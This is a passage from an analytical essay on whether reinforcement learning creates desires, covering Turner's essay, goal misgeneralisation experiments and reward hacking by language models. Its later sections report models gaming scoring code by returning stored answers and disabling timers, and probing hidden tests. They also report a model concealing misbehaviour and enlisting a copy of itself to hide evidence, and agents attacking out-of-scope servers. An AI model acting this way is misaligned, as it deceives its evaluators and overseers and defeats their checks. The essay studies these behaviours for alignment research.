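A related method, Monte Carlo control, is closer to Holton and Berridge's rolling mean. The agent follows one policy many times, averages the total reward that followed each action in each situation, then shifts towards the actions with higher averages.

Actor-critic learning combines a policy, the actor, with a critic that predicts reward. In a common version, the program multiplies the gradient by the prediction error instead of the reward. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.9 for binning and the actual reward is 1, the multiplier is only 0.1, and the policy hardly changes.

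Often the program needs the critic only during training, and afterwards the policy runs alone. In that case, the critic's estimates aren't beliefs on which the deployed policy acts. Similarly, a piano teacher who expected a poor performance may praise a decent one warmly, and her expectation affects what the pupil learns even if the pupil never knows what it was. Other versions use the critic when choosing actions. In the one Juanda Tan describes in *Can machines have desires?*, the critic's estimates help set the probability of each action.

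The remaining design plans with a learned model of reward. Butlin's example, R-Max, keeps one table of the situations that each action leads to and another of the reward in each situation. It calculates the total reward of every possible sequence of actions, up to a fixed number of steps, and takes the first action of the best sequence. Like the model-based rat, it would stop binning cans as soon as the table entry for a binned can dropped to 0.

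| Design | What the reward changes | What represents expected reward | Does the trained agent choose by it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | The policy's weights | Nothing has to | Not by design |
| Value-based | The stored values of actions | The stored values | Yes |
| Actor-critic | The policy's weights and the critic's estimates | The critic | Only if the critic's estimates feed into the choice |
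| Planning with a reward model | The reward model | The model's predictions | Yes |

Even the planning agent needn't pursue the reward signal itself. If its table listed a reward of 1 for a can in the bin and had no entry for tampering with the signal, the agent would plan to get cans into the bin. But if it learned that pressing some button brought a reward of 100, it would plan to press the button.

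The policy-gradient row also needs qualifying, because it describes what the programmer built and not what the network learned. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarded lever changes from time to time. If the network has a memory and receives its latest reward as an input, training can teach it to stay with a lever until it fails a few times and then switch. The network will keep doing this after training ends and its weights stop changing, so something inside it must track which lever gives the reward, although nobody designed a part to do that. A large policy network may therefore learn to predict reward even though its learning rule doesn't require it.

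### Turner's two claims

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning theory, published *Reward is not the optimization target* in 2022. The essay makes two claims, and one could be true without the other.

Turner predicts that trained networks won't come to value the reward signal for its own sake and above other things. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Turner also argues that reward acts by changing the network, and thinks many researchers are therefore mistaken to read a reward function as a statement of how good different outcomes are.

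He supports the prediction with an example about pizza. Someone goes out with friends, and her first bite of pizza produces a reward signal in her brain. On the way, she had thought that the pizza shop was nearby and that it would be fun to see her friends. The signal makes her more likely to think and act in these ways again. If she had gone in thinking that pizza would activate her reward circuitry, the signal would have strengthened that thought instead, and she would have come to care a little more about reward itself. So reward can produce a reward optimizer, most directly by strengthening a concern with reward that already influences what the agent does.

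Suppose the robot learns that its designer delivers each reward by pressing a button, which the robot could press itself. Training has strengthened whatever led it to bin cans, and that gives it no reason to press the button. It may even have a reason not to, because it can foresee that pressing would turn it into a robot that cares about the button and stops binning cans. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope adds that the robot might still want power over the button, to stop anyone from changing its aims rather than to get reward.

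Turner argues that the theorems that seem to contradict him don't apply to agents in the real world. These theorems show that certain algorithms are bound to find the policy that earns the most reward. If human learning met their conditions, everyone would eventually take cocaine because it is very rewarding. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so real agents leave most actions untried and never learn from the rewards those actions would have brought.

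In a September 2023 note, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include the widely used actor-critic method PPO but not the planning agent. Even in the original, he expected agents to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward, as people do. He thinks most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure. If pleasure were the same thing as the reward signal, this would come close to making them reward optimizers by his own definition, but he believes the two are different.

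The claim about reward functions is partly a matter of words. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote an earlier paper on trained agents whose goals differ from their training objective, comments that people can agree completely about how training works and still disagree about whether to call reward an objective. There is some reason to call it one, because the policy-gradient rule, averaged over many attempts, moves the weights in the direction that most increases expected reward. Training therefore pushes towards higher reward even if the policy doesn't aim at it.

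Turner's dispute with Yoshua Bengio may have been about this difference. In the discussion under *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner says he challenged Bengio's claim, made in a talk, that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward. A reader suggested that Bengio might have meant only that training searches for a policy that maximises reward, but Turner was fairly sure that Bengio was describing the trained agents.

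### Three replies

Planning agents like R-Max choose whatever they predict will bring the most reward, and Turner concedes this by leaving them out of the note. This matters because a highly capable agent will presumably plan. Jacob Cannell argues in the comments that Turner's robot already plans. If the robot can predict how pressing the button would change it, then it has a model of the future, and Cannell expects it to use that model to get more reward.

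Turner answers that people noticed vices were habit-forming long before they knew about reward circuits. Someone can foresee that one cigarette will lead to others, and refuse it for that reason. This seems right, because an agent that foresees several futures still needs some way to rank them. R-Max ranks them by reward only because its programmer designed it to. A policy network that learned to plan might rank them by the number of cans in the bin.

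Another reply is that training selects for whatever earns reward. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more than trying to do the task, so training will favour systems that choose this way. Suppose a person rewards the robot for each room that looks tidy in a photograph. In 95 of 100 rooms, the robot can make the room look tidy only by binning the cans. The other five have no bin, but the robot can hide the cans under the sofa. A robot that only bins cans earns 95 rewards, and one that does whatever the person will reward earns 100.

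Turner answers that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours heading for red objects just as strongly as pursuing reward. He also points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making this their main aim. His first point holds for the 95 rooms, but in the other five, reward and task diverge, so training favours one over the other. Christiano says the two would have to match perfectly to prevent this, which is an extremely strong condition.

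Steven Byrnes and alignment researcher Richard Ngo reply that training may never break the tie. A robot that comes to want binned cans early on may never try hiding them, and so never earn the extra reward. Once it is clever enough, it may also avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Training pushes in the direction Christiano describes, but what the agent ends up wanting also depends on what it wanted first and how much it explored.

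The most serious difficulty for Turner's prediction is that capable models may come to represent their own training. His pizza example assumes that thoughts about reward are rare at the start. That is plausible for a robot that begins with random weights, but a language model has been trained on a lot of text about reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. In 2022 Turner wrote that he hadn't yet analysed this case. He also noted that when training is varied, many tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, while each task reinforced its own specific skills only occasionally.

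*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, develops this idea in a toy mathematical model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at each kind of task and thinks about how its work will be scored in one attempt out of 50. With 10 kinds of task, training can strengthen thoughts about scoring 20 times in total, and the thoughts specific to each task 98 times. With 100 kinds of task, it can strengthen thoughts about scoring 200 times, but the thoughts specific to each task still only 98 times. In the essay's model, even a very rare tendency to think about reward can become stronger than task-specific thoughts if the training is varied enough.

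One commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that this requires the learning to transfer from one kind of task to another, and suggests that thinking about reward might help a model discover better strategies, even if it isn't much use at first. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* stresses the starting point, because the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to try early. These are all models of what training could do, and they don't show how often training produces reward-seeking in real systems.

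### Turner's later reply

By 2025, language models often exploited their tests, for example by writing programs that just returned the answers a test would check for. Researchers call this reward hacking, and many people asked Turner whether it showed he was wrong.

In December 2025 he replied that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. A model might try to increase the reward signal for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the number. Or it might score well in a way its designers didn't intend, which he calls specification gaming. He argued that nearly all known cases were specification gaming, whereas his essay was about agents that pursue the signal.

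Turner accepted that an agent's behaviour often can't reveal its motive. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, or wanting reward as a means to something else. He also said he now thought direct pursuit of reward more likely than he had in 2022, partly because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. But he still predicted that it wouldn't arise spontaneously.

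The distinction is fair, but it leaves out an important case. A model might choose an answer because it believes the answer will score well, yet have no interest in overwriting the score itself. This is reward-seeking in the sense that matters for the belief account, and it would show up as specification gaming. Olli Järviniemi, who had ranked the essay among the best of its year, later wrote that reward-seeking is entirely compatible with its main point. The essay shows that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but it leaves open how common reward-seeking is.

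### Turner and the direct account

Turner's view of artificial agents resembles Holton and Berridge's view of addicts. In both, a reward signal can create a motive to pursue something other than reward. The strawberry-eating creature comes to want strawberries, the robot comes to put cans in the bin, and neither has to desire reward first.

The two views also agree that reward becomes dangerous once the agent has experienced it. The man outside the house did not crave cocaine before he first used it, and Turner's robot has no motive to press the button until a press has rewarded it. Turner accepts that if the robot happens to press the button early in training, it will become more likely to press it again. He advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can foresee the effects of pressing it, and he compares this to keeping cocaine away from children.

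The A-signal attaches to whatever the creature is eating, while the policy-gradient rule adjusts each weight according to its effect on the probability of the action, so a part of the network that was active at the same time but didn't affect the action gets no credit. Neither can separate features that always occur together, such as being a can and being red if every can in training is red.

Turner's argument requires reward to help form lasting desires, as dopamine does, but not to trigger them. If the designer switches off the reward after training, the robot will still bin the next can it sees, because past rewards have set the weights that process the camera image. The robot has no equivalent of the amphetamine that made rats work harder for sugar during a cue, unless a designer adds one. Evidence that dopamine amplifies wanting in the moment therefore neither supports nor undermines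 Turner's view.

Holton and Berridge also expect cravings to persist when a person believes the drug is worthless. The policy-gradient rule does not imply that a trained network's motives will persist in the same way. A network could learn to bin cans only when it has no evidence that binning them is harmful, and it would stop as soon as it got such evidence. How well a trained motive resists new information depends on what the network has learned, so we can find out only by testing the network.

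### Can a trained network want anything?

So far "want" has been shorthand for whatever training produces in an agent. Tan argues that some programs literally have desires, using Schroeder's reward theory of desire. The theory doesn't require pleasure, which helps Tan's case because programs presumably feel none. Tan cites a 1991 experiment by Lamb and colleagues as evidence that people can treat something as a reward without enjoying it. Heroin addicts in hospital pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a dose of morphine they rated as worthless, but wouldn't do this for salt water.

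Tan's example is an actor-critic program that balances a pole on a cart by moving the cart forwards or backwards. To show that the program represents anything, Tan uses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory of representation. The program keeps the pole upright whichever way it starts to fall, and does so because feedback has shaped its behaviour, not by accident. It also relies on internal numbers that correspond to something, such as the prediction error, which matches the difference between expected and actual reward. Tan concludes that the program represents things, some of them as rewards, and can therefore have desires.

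But it isn't clear what the program desires. Tan thinks it most plausibly represents the reward number itself as a reward. If so, it wants a high number rather than an upright pole, which is the opposite of what Turner would predict. On Schroeder's theory, the program would desire an upright pole only if it used its own representation of the pole to produce the learning signal. An animal's brain does something like this, but in most artificial systems the designer's code calculates the reward separately and passes it to the learner.

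Once designers fix the weights and remove the critic, the program no longer produces a learning signal. Schroeder's theory then seems to imply that the program has lost its desires, although it balances the pole exactly as before. Someone who accepts the action-based definition of desire would find this absurd.

Butlin's account of agency avoids this problem by looking at a system's history. He starts from Fred Dretske's view that agents have learned to respond selectively to features of their surroundings. Butlin objects that this would include AlexNet, a program that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's answers don't affect which image comes next, and its feedback gives the correct label. A reinforcement learner's actions usually affect what it meets next, and it learns to choose them partly for those effects. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if its outputs result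 from learning that is sensitive to their consequences.

By this test, DQN and R-Max are agents, and they remain so after training stops because the same history still explains what they do. A network that learned to copy DQN's moves from labelled examples is not an agent, even if it plays identically. A language model that has only learned to predict the next word isn't one either, because its guesses during training never changed what it read next. Reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps could make it an agent. The robot's single choice about a can is too simple to count because it doesn't affect the next situation the robot faces.

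Being an agent in this sense doesn't determine what the agent wants. For Butlin, a reinforcement learner's outputs are correct if they help to maximise reward. Suppose a more capable robot keeps binning cans after its designer has stopped rewarding it. It fails by the standard its training set, but it may still be getting what it wants. On the action-based definition, it wants cans in the bin only if it would find another way to get them there if its usual route were blocked. The policy-gradient rule can strengthen a fixed series of movements as easily as a flexible search for the bin, so knowing how the robot learned isn't enough to tell whether it has a desire or a habit.

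## Goal misgeneralisation: a wrong desire, a wrong belief or a habit?

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agents with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

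The reward was correct throughout, since the agents received it only for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy, something that accompanied reward in training. If an agent had run into the first enemy instead, that would only have shown that its skills didn't carry over.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, which makes the failure harder to measure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. They think the agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping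 against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often, and placing it randomly in more levels helped further. In a similar game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Varying the cheese's position within a larger region around the corner reduced the problem, but the mouse still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

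### A policy with two features

A very small policy can make the same mistake. Suppose it chooses between left and right using two features. The first, "coin", is 1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The second, "rightness", is always 2 and stands for whatever makes the right-hand direction easy for a network to pick out. Each feature has a weight:

probability of going right = 1 / (1 + e^−(coin weight × coin + rightness weight × rightness))

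Both weights start at 0, so the agent goes right with probability 0.5. It happens to go right, finds the coin there and gets a reward of 1. With a step size of 0.5, the policy-gradient rule raises each weight by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × the feature's value, which gives weights of 0.25 for coin and 0.5 for rightness. If the coin is now on the left, the weighted sum is 0.25 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.75, and the agent still goes right with probability about 0.68.

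More training of the same kind makes this worse. As long as the coin is on the right, the rightness weight rises twice as fast as the coin weight. When the coin weight reaches 1 and the rightness weight reaches 2, the agent goes right with probability 0.95 even if the coin is on the left.

Like the robot that binned cans, this policy has no quantity that stands for expected reward, so it has no false prediction to correct. It doesn't represent the end of the level either, so it has no goal of getting there. The example shows that reward can produce the CoinRun mistake without a false belief, but a network with millions of weights may have learned something more complicated.

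### Three explanations of CoinRun

The CoinRun agent may have a habit of moving right. It may have a false belief that the right end pays, together with a desire for reward. Or it may have an intrinsic goal of reaching the right end. The tests that separate habits from desires in animals give different predictions for each:

| Explanation | The usual path is blocked, but a detour leads round to the right end | The agent can observe that the right end no longer pays |
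|---|---|---|
| Habit of moving right | Keeps pushing right | Carries on |
| False belief that the right end pays | Takes the detour | Stops once it learns this |
| Intrinsic goal of reaching the right end | Takes the detour | Carries on |

The original result doesn't distinguish between a wrong desire, a wrong belief and a habit, because all three would lead the agent to run past the coin when the usual path is open. The agent also couldn't find out that reaching the right end no longer brought reward. It chose each move from a single picture of the game, with no memory of earlier pictures, and its reward was not among its inputs. So even an agent that falsely believed the right end brought reward would have kept acting on that belief.

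Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues provides some evidence. They had trained the agent with an actor-critic method, so they could compare the policy's actions with the critic's predictions. The critic gave its highest values to positions near the end wall, and the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just in front of it.

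If the critic's estimate is a belief about reward, it is false, but the policy didn't act on it. The result also counts against the policy having a goal of reaching the wall, and fits a habit of moving right or a goal of getting as far right as possible. The policy might still contain its own reward prediction, which the critic's output wouldn't reveal.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares how likely a path would be from an agent pursuing some reward with how likely it would be from a simple device reacting to what was in front of it. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from an agent. For a path that wandered randomly until it happened on a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, and they say the calculation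 quickly becomes impractical for larger environments. The test also can't distinguish a false belief from an intrinsic goal, because an agent that wanted to be at the old position would take the same path as one that expected to find its reward there.

In another of their games, the agent behaved more like the miser who comes to want money for its own sake. It got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had. An agent that understood the game and wanted keys only to open chests would have done neither.

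### An agent that could observe its reward

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that did have evidence that its behaviour no longer earned reward. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. It received its past reward as an input. In training it sometimes had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the order after the partner had gone.

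The experimenters then gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following the partner, received repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

If the agent had followed its partner because it expected reward, the penalties should have changed that expectation. Following a partner around obstacles is also more flexible than repeating a fixed series of movements. An intrinsic goal of following the partner therefore explains the result well. But the partners in training had always been right, so the network may never have learned to treat a penalty as evidence against a partner, and a false belief that following brings reward could have survived. The agent may also have followed out of well-practised habit. One way to test for this would be to hide the partner and see whether the agent looked for it.

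Calling such cases goal misgeneralisation doesn't settle whether they involve a wrong desire, a wrong belief or a habit. Shah and colleagues say their definition doesn't require the model to have an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it. The behaviour only has to be consistent with the wrong goal, and the agent has to be capable of achieving the right one.

### Redirecting the mouse

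In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside the network of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had been trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. Turner supervised the project.

The mouse didn't always make the same mistake. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. It was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps to it. If the mouse were planning an efficient route, its choice should depend on the number of steps. The effect of straight-line distance looks more like a cue triggering a desire, though the similarity is only in behaviour.

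The researchers looked at 128 channels halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze, and eleven of them tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether these eleven affected behaviour, the researchers replaced their values with ones recorded in another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the point of choice in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

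They then set one number out of 32,768 to a large positive value, at a position where there was no cheese. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the path to the top right corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than editing all eleven channels. So the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

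These results are evidence against a pure habit of heading for the corner. The mazes differ, so the mouse has to use the layout to find its way to a new place. But the edit probably left the mouse's desire unchanged. Mini and colleagues report that the network acted as if the cheese were where the edited values put it. That is more like giving someone a false belief about where the coffee is than removing her desire for coffee.

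They could also weaken the pursuit of cheese. They recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference from its activity while the mouse was running. The mouse then often ignored the cheese, but the researchers say this was often equivalent to stopping the network from perceiving it. Adding the difference instead didn't make the mouse pursue cheese more.

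The best explanation is that training gave this network several goals, or at least tendencies to approach several things, and that the surroundings affect which one guides its behaviour. The researchers didn't find a prediction of reward that the mouse was acting on, but they didn't rule one out, because they were looking for representations of the cheese and not of expected reward.

### Plans and goals in other networks

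Other agents trained without a model of the world also do more than react. *Sokoban* is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get stuck. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that a network trained on the game represents sequences of future actions and that these plans affect what it does. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers decoded such plans from a network and altered its internal state so that it formed a different plan, such as pushing a box along a needlessly long route. The network then carried out the new plan.

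This rules out a simple habit for the Sokoban agent and shows that a learning rule without planning can produce an agent that plans. It doesn't show why the agent plans to put boxes on targets. The plan would look the same whether the agent predicts reward for putting them there or has the boxes' final positions as a goal.

The same difficulty arises with language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined a model moving through a grid towards a goal square. The researchers could decode plans several steps long from its internal activity, and a rough map that included its own position and the goal's. Its moves broadly fitted what they decoded. The model evidently represented where the goal was, but such a map is closer to a belief than a desire. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for explicit representations of the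 goal itself in models carrying out coding tasks, where a goal such as writing a sorting program breaks down into smaller ones.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program failed. This is a reason to doubt that a goal can be read off the weights. But the small networks were classifiers, not agents, and the cheese channels were found in a network's activity while it was choosing moves, which may be much easier to interpret than weights.

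*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a method that trains a policy as a decision tree, so that a person can follow every step. One such agent consistently reached its goal in a room containing lava. The tree showed that the agent had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty space on its left, which made it follow the wall. It had not learned how to get around the lava. This is clearly a habit, and the researchers found it without designing a test in which the agent failed. After they retrained the agent on randomised rooms, it could solve those too.

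### Correcting the agent

If an agent falsely believes that reaching the right end brings reward, information should be enough to correct the belief, provided that the agent can take it in. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a case of this kind. Its agents propose their own targets and then plan how to reach them. A separate estimator assesses whether a target is feasible. Because the agents use this estimate when they choose, a better estimator makes them less likely to favour a bad target.

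*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a planner with a biased model of reward. If its designers improve only its knowledge of what its actions lead to, it may pursue the wrong goal more competently. The same would be true of an agent with an intrinsic goal of reaching the right-hand end, since a better map would help it get there.

An agent like the original CoinRun one can't use a new fact about reward. Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom worked for Aligned AI, corrected their agent by giving information to the training process instead. Their proprietary algorithm compared the old levels with unrewarded new ones and produced two guesses about what the reward was for, roughly "get the coin" and "go to the right". A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. After another 100,000 steps of training on the chosen guess, the agent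 got the coin in 71.70 per cent of new levels. The person's choice supplied only one bit of information, which was enough to identify the right goal, but the policy still needed retraining.

Wider training can work whichever explanation is right, because rewards can reshape habits, predictions and goals. In the two-feature example, suppose the coin is on the left and the agent goes left when its coin weight is 0.25 and its rightness weight is 0.5. The reward raises the coin weight to about 0.59 and lowers the rightness weight to about −0.18. The next time the coin is on the left, the probability of going right is only 0.28. But the agent learns this only if it goes left, which it does about a third of the time with its early weights and only about one time in 21 once they have reached 1 and 2.

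It also has to meet enough levels where the coin is on the left. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally that training which doesn't distinguish between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. A few levels that do distinguish them may not be enough. Suppose a mouse always goes to the corner, where it finds the cheese in 99 mazes out of 100. If it scores 1 for finding the cheese and 0 otherwise, its average is 0.99. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore leave the mouse's behaviour unchanged.

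In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues propose training on the mazes where the agent has most to gain. Regret is the difference between the best score an agent could get in a maze and the score it does get. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in 99 of the mazes and 1 in the last, so an adversary that looks for high regret will keep giving it mazes like the last one. The researchers prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum will also score close to the best possible on any mixture of the available mazes.

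The method helps but isn't perfect. With ordinary random training, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the three games until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1 per cent of levels distinguished the goals. The strongest version succeeded in every game even when only one level in 100,000 did so, but it was given the best possible score for each level. When it had to estimate that score, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Designers must also be able to generate levels that distinguish the goals and reward the agent correctly in them.

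### Earlier goals that survive later training

Designers might hope to correct a wrong goal by training the agent on the right one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens to the old goal. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one shape and then another. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it hadn't seen in training. The choices were consistent enough that, in 89.73 per cent of the pairs not used to fit the scores, a single score for each object predicted which one an agent would choose more often.

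After the second stage, the agents were still attracted to what they had valued in the first, even if it no longer brought reward. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, that feature became more attractive, and the new feature gained less than it would have otherwise.

Brown and Young explain this with a model much like the two-feature policy. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training moves the value of the rewarded object to a fixed target. Suppose the target is 10 and the agent learns about all features equally fast. Training on a red cross gives red and cross 5 each. A red ring now starts at 5, so training on it has to add only another 5, shared equally between red and ring:

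| Feature | After the red cross | After the red ring | If trained only on the red ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Cross | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

In this simplified case, the agent would prefer a red cross, worth 12.5, to the red ring it had just trained on, worth 10. The weak value of the ring resembles blocking in animals. The rule also has the form of a prediction-error rule, because the change depends on how far the present value falls short of the target. But the values in the model determine what the agent pursues, and they don't predict how much reward it will get.

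A set of goals explains consistent choices between new objects more easily than one fixed habit does, although learned tendencies to approach certain features would also fit. The study doesn't test for false beliefs, because the agents never had a chance to observe that a feature no longer led to reward and change their choices without retraining. Brown and Young used one type of network and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. A version of their model that ignored training order did nearly as well, so order probably matters less than which goals the agent trained on. If the result holds for larger systems, training an agent on the right goal afterwards may add that goal without removing the wrong one.

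## Language models that exploit their reward against what they know

Unlike the agents in mazes and platform games, which had no information about what their designers wanted, many language models can describe in detail what their users want. Some of them cheat on tasks anyway. They seem similar to an addict who takes a drug he thinks is worthless. If the similarity is real, it is evidence that reward can create a motive that knowledge doesn't remove.

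### What models say when they cheat

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives many examples. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring system had already calculated the correct answer to check o3's work, and o3's program found that answer and returned it. It also disabled the function the scorer needed to measure running time, so the program seemed to finish almost instantly. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said its exploits were what the user wanted.

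In one set of METR's tasks, o3 did reward hacking of this kind in 0.7 per cent of runs. In a second set it did so more than 43 times as often, perhaps because it could read the whole scoring function, and on one task it cheated in every run.

METR also tried adding instructions to the prompt for one task, and MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces some of the results. o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt, and in 19 of 20 when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended. The difference could easily be chance, but the instruction clearly didn't stop the cheating. Even when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

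People who do the same tasks earn more for better scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models do. It adds that people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late.

In another task, models often assumed that the answers to some programming problems were stored where they could read them, and wrote code to find them. There were no such answers. The models were a little like the cocaine users who search the floor for white specks, and their behavior is ambiguous in the same way. They may have acquired a tendency to look for answers whether or not there are any, or they may just have been wrong about where the answers were.

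### The user's wishes and the score

o3's "no" was an answer about what the user wanted, not about what would score well. A student who copies in an exam knows that the teacher disapproves, but copies because he expects a better mark. In the same way, o3 might want a high score and believe that cheating will get it one. An instruction not to cheat tells the model more about the user's wishes, but gives it little reason to think that cheating will score badly. To resemble the man who wants cocaine he thinks worthless, o3 would have to cheat while believing that cheating earned nothing. METR's results are therefore compatible with the belief account.

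Cheating by language models doesn't establish that reward can create desires directly either. METR points out that the models receive no training reward for their scores in its evaluations, so their cheating is evidence of what they learned earlier. Like the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin, a model might be acting from habit, pursuing something it now wants for its own sake, or wrongly expecting a reward.

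METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests were. In another, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

The cheating made it hard to say how capable the model was. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Counting cheating as failure, as METR usually does, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

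Under METR's usual rule, cheating greatly reduced the model's measured performance. If GPT-5.6 Sol had known about this rule and still cheated, that would be evidence of a motive that doesn't depend on expected reward. But it may well have assumed that its exploits would work.

METR also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour, and that in incidents OpenAI had shared, it tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence. A simple habit of cheating wouldn't explain this, because to hide evidence a model needs some idea of how an observer would interpret it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face's servers was out of scope, and attacked them anyway.

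### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better test changes only what the model believes about the score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI came close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

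The researchers taught the model the grader's preferences through synthetic document finetuning. They trained it to predict the text of thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks, all written as though some claim about the grader were true. They didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or guess that it was being tested. The documents described what the grader preferred but never showed a model acting on it, and this training didn't reward the model for any action. It was more like telling a rat that the sugar has gone bad than letting the rat taste it again.

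One set of documents isn't enough. Suppose a model learns that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way of writing certain loops in the programming language Python, and starts using them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. The first learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and the second learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

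grader gap = rate of comprehensions when only the grader wants them − rate of comprehensions when only users want them

The gap is about zero for a model that follows neither preference, negative for one that follows only the users' preference, and positive for one that follows only the grader's.

The researchers applied the test to four checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of the training run that developed o3's abilities. None had received safety training. Across 14 kinds of coding task, the model increasingly followed the grader as training went on, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the model's tendency to follow one over the other changed much less.

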